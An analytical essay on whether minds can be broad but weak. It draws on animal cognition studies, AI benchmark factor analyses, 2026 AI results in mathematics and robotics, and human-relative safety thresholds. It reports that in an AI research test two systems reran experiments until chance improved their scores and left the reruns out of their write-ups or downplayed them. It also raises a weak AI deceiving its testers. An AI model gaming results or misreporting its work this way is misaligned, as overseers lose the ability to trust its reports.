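Yudkowsky emphasises the breadth of human ability. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans did not evolve instincts for engineering or physics, so he infers that our brains have some central ability, which he calls general intelligence, to learn subjects our ancestors never encountered. He distinguishes this from the g factor, which describes differences between people. He points out that someone trying to build the first aircraft should ask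 how birds stay up at all, rather than why some pigeons fly faster than others.

Humans are the only species we know of with this ability, so we easily confuse it with how well humans perform overall. But we evolved from earlier apes, so we also have specialised skills for walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other. Yudkowsky suggests that a mind could have the central ability without these skills. It might learn as many kinds of things as we do but be worse at them. No known animal is like this, though AI systems may be.

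This argument shows that general intelligence and human-level intelligence are different ideas, but it doesn't show that a weaker mind with our breadth is likely. The central ability might require so much memory or speed that any mind with it is close to our level.

Yudkowsky also sets a demanding standard for generality, counting a mind as general only if it can learn a much wider range of things than a chimpanzee can. Crows and octopuses do not meet this standard, even if they performed about equally well on every test in a battery.

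Others think animals already have general intelligence, just less of it than we do. On this view, a person with a doctorate is no more general than a child, and a human is hardly more general than a chimpanzee. Every animal has to predict what it will sense next, act in time and learn from its mistakes. A mouse does this with a brain that seems to be built and to work much like a small human brain. If engineers could build an artificial mouse, the argument goes, they could probably scale it up until it matched a person's intelligence.

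Resemblance between brains doesn't prove much about what animals can learn. A chimpanzee's brain is far more like a human's than a mouse's is, but chimpanzees don't learn algebra. Either the difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains matters a great deal, or an important change is too subtle to stand out in a general comparison of brains.

### What counts as a new kind of task

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses an even stricter definition and concludes that even humans are very far from general, because we would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program will do. A reader objected that nothing with limited computing power could do this. Since every possible mind would fail this standard, it doesn't help us compare a crow with a person.

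Yudkowsky and his opponents disagree about whether human skills involve new kinds of task or harder versions of old ones. Suppose a chimpanzee can handle six kinds of task, each up to difficulty 3, and fails at algebra, grammar, map-reading and law. If these four are only the hard end of the first six (algebra as advanced counting, for example), the chimpanzee has a capability of 3 and a spread of 0, so it is perfectly general. If they are four more kinds of task, each with easy problems that the chimpanzee also fails, the same behaviour gives it a capability of 1.8 and a spread of about 1.5.

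Whichever definition we choose, it is unclear whether an animal-like mind with more memory, more neurons and more time to learn would come to learn as many kinds of thing as a person does. It might also need some mechanism that animals lack. Yudkowsky leaves this open, listing new mental processes, improvements to old ones and larger brains as possible factors.

### Children and apes on the same tests

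*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the Primate Cognition Test Battery. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. They should have done better on every task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans had evolved special skills for learning from other people.

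| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks, while the orangutans did somewhat worse. On social tasks, the children were right about twice as often as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which children use to learn everything else.

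The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from social learning, which the battery measured with only three trials per subject. Without those trials, the children's social score would be about 69% and the chimpanzees' about 49%.

The children and chimpanzees also differed on individual causality tasks, despite their equal overall scores. One of the four tasks was a single trial that required using a stick to reach a reward, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. On the other three, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%, a gap slightly larger than the one in communication. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

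The battery may also miss important differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, macaques and baboons scored largely like apes. Ravens came close to apes on most of an adapted version. Because so many species score alike, similar scores from children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that their physical understanding is equal.

Most of the battery measures what an animal can already do, whereas Yudkowsky's idea of generality concerns what it can learn. A child of two and a half scores the same as a chimpanzee on physical tasks, but will probably be reading and multiplying within a few years. The social learning task, in which subjects had to copy a solution they had just watched, comes closest to measuring learning, and it produced by far the largest gap. The wide range of human abilities may therefore begin with a fairly narrow advantage in learning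 from others.

### Cumulative culture

A small advantage in learning from others can have very large effects over many generations. *Harvard Magazine*'s "What Makes Humans Smart?" (2023) presents the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. Biologists call the result cumulative culture, because each generation starts with what earlier ones worked out.

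A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can turn a small difference between individuals into a large one between species. Suppose each generation invents ten skills and passes on a fixed share of all its skills. If the young learn half of them, the population levels off at 20 skills. If they learn 90%, it levels off at 100, and if they learn 99%, at 1,000. A young animal that learns 99% of what its elders know is only slightly better at learning than one that learns 90%, but its population ends up with ten times as many skills.

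If old skills also help in inventing new ones, the number of skills may grow without limit. If each generation passes on 99% of its skills, the total keeps growing as long as each generation invents more than one skill for every hundred it inherits. A gradual improvement in learning could therefore cross a threshold and suddenly change what a species achieves.

Culture can also improve how people think together. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that political, legal and scientific institutions help groups make better decisions.

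Human achievements are therefore poor evidence of what one human brain can do. Our species had brains of modern size for thousands of years before it built cities. Comparing a crow with an engineer compares more than their brains, because the engineer draws on centuries of books, schools and tools. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

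But culture can't be the whole explanation, because other animals don't absorb it when they have the chance. The apes in the 2007 study grew up in close contact with people and still rarely copied a solution. Something in the individual must make human children so much better at learning what others know.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, propose that other animals lack the ability to reason about relations between relations. Many animals can respond to a single relation, such as one cup being larger than another. Preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, which requires comparing two relations whose members look nothing alike.

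Some of their best evidence comes from an experiment with two baboons and two people. Each trial began with a sample of 16 icons that were either all the same or all different, and the subject had to choose another display with the same pattern. Both species learned the task. The researchers then reduced the sample to two icons. The people's performance barely changed. The baboons still did well when the two icons matched but fell to chance when the icons differed.

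Penn and colleagues attribute this to how varied the displays looked. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for identical icons and 4 bits for 16 different icons, but only 1 bit for two different icons. A baboon that judged variety would struggle to tell two different icons from two identical ones, while a person who thinks in terms of "same" and "different" would not.

Some apes, including three orangutans and a gorilla, have passed the task with only two items. Penn and colleagues reply that these animals could still have been judging variety. This is possible but hard to test, because with two items "different" and "not perfectly uniform" describe the same pairs.

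They find similar limits in other areas:

- Baboons that had learned to judge whether objects looked the same, and to sort them into food and non-food, needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category.
- Seven chimpanzees watched a person hide a miniature drink in a scale model of an enclosure, then searched the real one. When the hiding places looked identical and only their positions could help, two of the seven beat chance.
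- A chimpanzee named Sarah seemed to complete analogies between shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed and ignoring which ones.

Penn and colleagues find results from the crow family harder to explain. In one study, eight hooded crows learned to choose card A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then had so much extra practice with D and E that, if only rewards mattered, they should have come to prefer D to B. After each choice, some crows also saw a circle under the card, and the circles shrank steadily from A to E. These crows still chose B over D, but crows that saw circles of equal size did not. Penn and colleagues accept that the history of rewards cannot explain this, but argue that the crows could have put the cards in order without understanding the logic of ordering.

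Penn and colleagues think the gap is more likely to have one shared cause than a separate adaptation for each area, since animals fail in much the same way in all of them. Their evidence is therefore compatible with the idea that animals are broad but weak. Tasks can be ranked by whether they involve objects, relations between objects, or relations between relations. An animal that succeeds up to the middle rank in every area and fails above it has high generality and a low limit. Penn and colleagues call the difference between humans and other animals a discontinuity, but a missing mechanism can keep an animal from doing the highest-ranked tasks without reducing the number of areas in which it succeeds at lower ones.

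Penn and colleagues doubt that language, the obvious candidate for that mechanism, is enough. They cite a man whose brain damage left him unable to produce or understand sentences, but who still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. Some people with dementia lose the ability to combine relations while their language remains largely normal. The man had learned to speak before his brain was damaged, so language might already have shaped it. But Penn and colleagues point out that we would then need to explain why language reshapes human brains and not those of apes who spend years learning symbols.

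Other researchers dispute how deep the divide goes. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they first had the experiences that prepare children to do so. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepts that animals don't handle such relations as humans do but asks whether external symbols produce the difference. Griffin, a grey parrot, later succeeded with four cups, which also looks like more than a response to appearances, although he may have pictured the hiding places.

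Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. This objection is important because those species might have shown us the intermediate stages. One of them may have had the kind of mind Yudkowsky imagines, as broad as ours but less capable.

### More resources or a new mechanism

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, make the clearest case that greater mental resources were enough to produce the gap. They argue that humans evolved brains that can handle more information overall and pass more of it between memory, attention, learning and other systems. They think that evidence for special human abilities often doesn't distinguish them from this general difference. Piantadosi calls the rival explanations "silver bullet" theories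 because each relies on a single decisive change (Carnegie Mellon University, *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*).

More of the same resource, such as memory, can produce a new ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB, which requires remembering at least four items. An animal that can remember only three will never recognise the pattern, however long it practises, while one that can remember four may recognise it at once. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference in memory capacity for a difference in kind.

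Simple memory span probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because crows, monkeys and dolphins have spans not much shorter than people's. If capacity does explain it, the important difference is probably how much information the brain's systems can share, which is harder to measure than memory for a list.

Pilot whales may have more cortical neurons than people, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which extra neurons are enough. This doesn't refute Cantlon and Piantadosi, because whale neurons may be connected less effectively, and whales have no hands to make tools or keep records.

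Improvements in shared underlying abilities could explain why humans outdo chimpanzees at so many things. Yudkowsky points out that forging iron, captaining a ship and fighting with a spear look unrelated but may all depend on planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen. A brain that became better at these would improve at all three activities without evolving an instinct for any of them. This explanation is equally consistent with the improvements coming from larger resources or from new mechanisms. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe the matter as still poorly understood.

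### Could general intelligence be all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm that a mind either has or lacks. The essay is about AI, but its argument also covers animals. Ruthenis compares the algorithm to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough memory and time. There are some programs that a computer falling just short of Turing-completeness cannot run.

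Ruthenis describes a general mind as one that can form a new concept and immediately plan with it. If you had forgotten noughts and crosses and someone explained the rules, you could work out that the centre square is a good first move before playing a game. Ruthenis thinks animals can't do this, because they learn what a thing is and what to do about it together, through rewards.

The weak form of this algorithm would be hard to recognise. It might have little memory or computing power, and instincts might usually override it. Nearly all of the mind's behaviour would then come from specialised skills, as it would in a mind without the algorithm.

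Herrmann and colleagues' results with children partly support this. Overall scores on the physical tasks did not set the children apart from the apes, but scores on the social learning task clearly did. The right kind of test may therefore reveal general intelligence long before it is fully developed.

Ruthenis's main argument from animals is that their minds would be far more diverse if intelligence had no universal form. Octopuses, for example, might carry out successful plans that we could never understand. Ruthenis says humans can instead always work out what an animal is doing and why. This overstates how much we understand, since nobody can yet say what most sperm whale codas are for. Tests designed around human abilities could also miss other abilities. And even if we eventually understand every animal, that may show only that patient investigators with instruments and written records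 can understand a great deal.

Some birds also come close to doing what Ruthenis thinks animals cannot. Scrub-jays hid food in a room where they had been given no breakfast, on the first evening they had the chance, and some New Caledonian crows discarded useless objects before seeing what the objects would do. Associative learning might explain part of this behaviour. But if the weak form of general intelligence is so hard to detect, an animal's limited behaviour can't show that it lacks the algorithm. Ruthenis concedes that the distinction is especially hard to draw with animals, which keep learning.

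A critic in the discussion below the essay gives a simpler account, in which many animals may have passed the threshold for general minds long ago, if it is as low as the one for Turing-completeness, which very simple machines can meet. Humans would then differ because language and culture let them accumulate better concepts to think with. Ruthenis replies that language and culture already require the algorithm. Penn and colleagues' evidence gives this reply some support, because years of symbol training have not given any animal a human command of grammar. But it doesn't show that the missing ability is all or nothing, and results on the matching task look more like a gradual improvement. Published successes with pigeons used 16 icons, while baboons manage with as few as three or four and some apes with two.

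## AI systems that are broad but weak

If an animal can be broad but weak, an AI system might be too, assuming that the combination doesn't depend on anything peculiar to evolved brains and that engineers improve their systems in steps, so a system does many things badly before it does them well. If both assumptions are true, AI systems should pass through a broad but weak stage, and some might stay there because they are cheap to run. Yudkowsky's idea of a mind with human breadth and less than human ability leads to the same expectation without relying on animals, which is useful because even ravens, the best candidates, are only a plausible example of a broad but weak animal.

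Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn very differently from any animal, mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Unlike an octopus, a language model starts with what people have worked out and written down over centuries, though it took no part in that cumulative culture. Its breadth may therefore come from the range of text it was trained on, and we can't predict much about how capable such a system will become from the way a crow learns.

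Language models also have no body to keep alive. Natural selection sets a minimum level for many of an animal's abilities at once, but an AI system can stay in use for years because it writes good code, even if it can't pick up a cup. This is a reason to expect AI systems' abilities to be more uneven than those of animals.

### Chatbots as "emerging AGI"

The first language models to attract wide attention were broad and weak. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had learned only to predict text from web pages, yet it could translate, summarise and answer questions without special training. It did all of these badly, and its summaries often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. Its successor, GPT-3, did better in 2020 but still made many elementary mistakes.

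In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) call a broad but weak system "emerging AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They classify AI systems by performance and generality separately. A system's performance is "emerging" if it equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person's, and "competent" if it reaches at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill. The higher levels are "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". A general system earns a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

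In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as "emerging AGI". These systems were "competent" at writing short essays and simple programming, but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. No general system had reached the competent level.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that such models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and perform many tasks in several languages. Morris and colleagues replied that performance must be measured as well as generality, since a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough. Both sides agreed about what the models could do, but disagreed about whether breadth alone was enough to call them AGI.

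The framework measures breadth coarsely, with only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality instead. A system that goes from handling just over half of all tasks to nearly all of them stays in the same column. The framework also defines performance by comparison with people, so it has the same problems as a difficulty scale based on human ability.

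Leading systems did not stay weak for long. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) combines scores on five standard tests for AI systems into a single score from 0 to 100. The tests cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 58 |
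| GPT-4o | 86 |
| o1-preview | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 |

The scale runs from the weakest model in the sample to the strongest, so Llama 2's score of 0 doesn't mean it failed everything. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Meta released Llama 2 that July, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so the whole scale covers about a year and a half of releases.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that systems from about 2024 still counted as "emerging" under the DeepMind framework. By late 2026, the leading systems were proving famous conjectures and had clearly left that level on most written tasks. Exactly when they left it is uncertain because, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, classifying systems clearly would require a standard set of tasks. A reasonable estimate is that leading language models were broad but weak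 for five or six years, counting from GPT-2.

Smaller language models are still broad but weak. A model that fits on a phone can translate, summarise, answer questions and write short programs, but it makes more mistakes than a large model at all of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) supports this pattern, reporting a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension scores and the logarithm of model size across 29 language models. Small models remain in use mainly because people find them cheap and convenient.

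### Strong but uneven systems

The strongest results of 2026 are in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a computer-checkable version in the proof language Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is as hard to improve even slightly on a standard method's approximate answer as it is to solve some of the hardest known puzzles exactly. Another result showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

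More results followed within weeks. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long.

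Even within mathematics, these systems are uneven. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help. She found its citations often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as a kind of raw research data. Writing a proof that a colleague can follow is an ordinary skill for a mathematician, and far more people can do it than could have proved the conjecture.

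A test of AI research gave a much weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model improves by learning from its own mistakes. The group then asked two AI systems that had never seen the paper on this method to invent something equally good. Each system had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

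GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for this. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they recognised this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

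Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out research as well as coming up with ideas.

This was a demanding comparison because it used a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. The test also used only one discovery, and a different one might have suited the systems better. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a successful new training method on demand, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher.

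One possible reason for the contrast with mathematics is that proofs are easier to check. Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so a system can try many approaches and find out whether each one worked. Testing a new training method requires slow, expensive experiments whose results vary by chance. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their systems to do well on them. If training also works best where grading is easy, AI systems should be strongest on tasks with a definite right answer. The results fit this explanation, but neither study tests it.

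Hong and colleagues tried to avoid that bias by using tasks from their own work at Epoch, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65%. These scores suggest that the systems could do a substantial part of ordinary office work but weren't ready to take over the job, although an average doesn't show how much their performance varied between tasks.

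### Animal tests and humanoid robots

Some researchers have tested AI systems on the kinds of problem psychologists give to animals. They use Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional laboratory in which a program controls an agent that looks for food. Its tasks come from experiments in comparative cognition, such as going around an obstacle or remembering where food disappeared. In 2019, programmers entered their systems in a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. Most of these systems had learned by trial and error in the simulator, so their training was more like a laboratory rat's than a chatbot's.

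*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put language models in control of the agent. The models could complete tasks of this kind without further training, so the researchers could compare them with the 2019 entrants and with human children. Learning from text and images had given the models some ability to act in a physical setting, but the children did better. The gap may have narrowed or closed since then.

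Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more recent test, with ten tasks for a simulated humanoid robot that has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each AI system practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The design resembles a good animal test, because success on the new scenes takes more than repeating a practised movement.

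The best system, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every system also passed the walking task every time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, leaving only 21 in the other 60 episodes. No system got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

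Part of this unevenness may come from the connection between the AI system and the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A failure with laundry might therefore come more from poor control of the hands than from poor understanding of the task. Macphail suspected that many animals' failures had similar causes.

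The humanoid test is the clearest evidence that a single system is uneven, because Astra was tested on all ten tasks. The other results come from different systems, just as the parrot results came from different parrots. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 15% on the research test, is older than the model that played the piano, and a third model may have proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

Whether a system with this profile counts as narrow depends on the difficulty scale. If the scale reflects how often people fail, loading a washing machine is near the bottom and proving the Unique Games Conjecture is near the top. A system that succeeds at the hardest tasks but fails at the easiest then gets a very low generality score. But handling loose cloth may take a great deal of computation that human brains do without any sense of effort, and a scale based on computation might rank loading the machine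 much higher. Morris and colleagues avoid the question by leaving physical tasks out of their definition, so a system could reach their highest level without being able to do any physical task.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

If AI models differ mainly in their overall level of ability, a model that beats another on one benchmark should usually beat it on the rest. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two opposite possibilities. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and scores on different benchmarks are unrelated. In the other, a single factor explains all of the correlation between benchmark scores.

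Most of the evidence suggests something closer to a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 language models, and Krakauer analyses smaller groups and cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that the main factor explains.

| Models compared | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share explained |
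|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac's sample | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19 models, after allowing for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

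Scores on different tests rise together more strongly across AI models than across animals. The result for 156 models implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks, compared with less than 0.3 for mice and about 0.56 across primate species.

A single underlying ability is only one possible cause. Developers train most language models on overlapping text, and larger models with more training tend to do better at everything. Later models also outperform earlier ones on nearly every test. Allowing for release date lowers the share from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the factor but not most of it. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what the benchmarks measure "achievement" because it resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

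Some analyses find more than one factor. A study of 29 language models found separate but related factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began building models that reason at length before answering, and that specialisation is increasing.

The evidence for this decline is thin because the 64% in the last row comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first factor would still explain about 60% of the variation on average by chance. The 64% therefore can't show whether the general factor has weakened, disappeared or stayed the same.

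Krakauer's evidence for hidden specialisation has a similar problem. After removing the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks, he finds that 7 of the 10 correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of individual correlations could still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science are positively correlated, as are school arithmetic and programming. This might reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, but nineteen models are too few to be confident of it.

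As with the G factor in animals, even a very strong general factor would not show that AI models are broad, because they could all share the same strengths and weaknesses. Factor analysis also can't use a task that every model fails, such as finishing a load of laundry, so it leaves out the failures that make the whole group narrow. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack good comparisons with human performance.

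Another approach is to penalise unevenness directly. A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scores AI systems in ten areas and takes the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this average lets very high scores in some areas make up for severe weaknesses in others. It recommends examining a range of averages that penalise low scores more heavily, such as the geometric mean. A system that scores 90 in five areas and 10 in the other five has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

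The geometric mean is a sensible correction for anyone who wants a single number, but it doesn't distinguish breadth from level. A system that scores 30 in all ten areas is broad but weak, yet it can have the same geometric mean as one that is nearly perfect in half the areas and very weak in the rest. The two systems could pose very different risks.

### How much warning a weak stage gives

The animal evidence correctly suggested that an intelligence can be broad without being highly capable. GPT-2 and the chatbots of 2023 were better examples than any raven, because researchers could give them thousands of questions and compare their answers directly, so animals were no longer needed to show that this was possible.

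Studying animals could not have shown us how long AI would stay broad but weak. A crow's descendants might take millions of years to evolve a much larger brain, but a company can train a larger model within months. Someone who reasoned from crows might well have expected this stage to last. Studying animals also could not have shown which abilities would improve first. An animal moves skilfully long before it does anything like mathematics, while AI systems were proving major theorems before they could load a washing machine.

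AI systems became strong at mathematics soon after people noticed they were weak at it. Morris and colleagues rated mathematics as one of the chatbots' weaker subjects in September 2023, and OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture 37 months later. Individual weaknesses can disappear much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

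A weak system can still show what kinds of tasks its successors may do well. A chatbot that writes faulty proofs or clumsy computer attacks gives people a reason to prepare for better versions, but they can't tell from it when those versions will arrive. Suppose researchers test for a dangerous ability every six months, and an adequate defence takes a year to build. If the ability goes from poor to excellent in six months, they might see failure in one test and success in the next. Anyone who waited for that success before starting work would then spend a year without an adequate defence.

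Tests that record partial progress give earlier warning than those that record only success or failure. Artificial Analysis gave partial credit, so GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 although it fully succeeded in only 61 episodes. Its 39 failures earned about a quarter of the available credit on average. Five dishes in 90 attempts is a poor result for a household robot, but it shows that the task is no longer impossible.

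Measurements of AI abilities may become less reliable just as they matter more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In Epoch's research test, both systems overstated what they had achieved, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. Such overstatement can cause a false alarm, and the extra checking takes up some of the time an early warning was supposed to provide.

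The spread of an ability is easier to predict than its first appearance. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its abilities are hard to withdraw after release. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that delay continues, defenders will have roughly half a year after a new ability appears in a leading closed system before it becomes freely available. That is enough time to fix known software flaws, but probably not to design and pass a law.

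## Safety thresholds defined by comparison with humans

Where developers and regulators set the threshold for extra precautions matters a lot when an ability can go from poor to excellent between two tests. One threshold that seems natural is "human-level" performance, a term people use in at least three senses. A system may match people on one task, such as chess, on an overall score in which its strengths make up for its weaknesses, or on nearly all tasks.

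An uneven system reaches these points at very different times. Suppose people score 10 on each of ten tasks. A system starts with scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and gains one point a year on every task. It matches people on its best task after one year, on its average after five and a half years, and on its worst task after ten. By then it outperforms them on the other nine and scores 19 on its best.

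Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that the comparison also depends on how much people differ. Everyone might score 50% on one test, while scores on another are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The human average is 50% on both, but a system that scores 40% on each is worse than everyone on the first and better than 40% of people on the second.

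### Yudkowsky's ladder

Yudkowsky replaces the single threshold with a scale of eight levels, each defined relative to the people who build or operate a system. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies the scale to one area of ability at a time.

| Level | Meaning | Example | What becomes a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its operators can't | Chess programs in 1966 | None of its tactics should surprise people |
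| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986 | A tactic may surprise people, but the overall result should not |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | People can't rely on winning, or on barriers that take about human ability to break |
| High-human | Matches exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 | It will probably see the strategies that people see |
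| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 | People can't foresee everything it might do |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess in about 2016 | It will see every opportunity that a person sees |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, in ways they may not understand | Go in 2017 showed early signs | It may act faster than people can react, or win from a much worse position |
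| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers in 2007 | Nothing specific, but it shows how much room for improvement exists |

The order of these thresholds can vary. People quickly learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play there is not superhuman. A system can also be strongly superhuman in a complicated field without being efficient, if it still makes mistakes that an expert would catch. The AI systems of 2026 have reached different thresholds for different tasks.

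Parity with humans is only one of the eight rungs, and some concerns begin below it. Yudkowsky adds that certain hazards might come from generality itself, whatever a system's level. His example is big-picture awareness, roughly an understanding of one's place in the wider world. A system that does most jobs worse than a person might still realise that it is a program, that people are testing it and that they can switch it off.

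This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to assume that danger begins only at parity with humans. Yudkowsky's claim is about when a problem can first appear, but how much harm a system could do still depends on how capable it is. A weak system that tried to deceive its testers would probably do so clumsily, and the testers might learn a lot from its attempts.

Arbital recommends dropping the term "human-level". One reason is that people often object that AI systems won't have a human balance of abilities, and the discussion never gets back to the risk.

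### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Defining "human-level" by an overall score requires a way to add up abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of doing this is arbitrary. A researcher would have to divide all possible goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. Another researcher could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different score.

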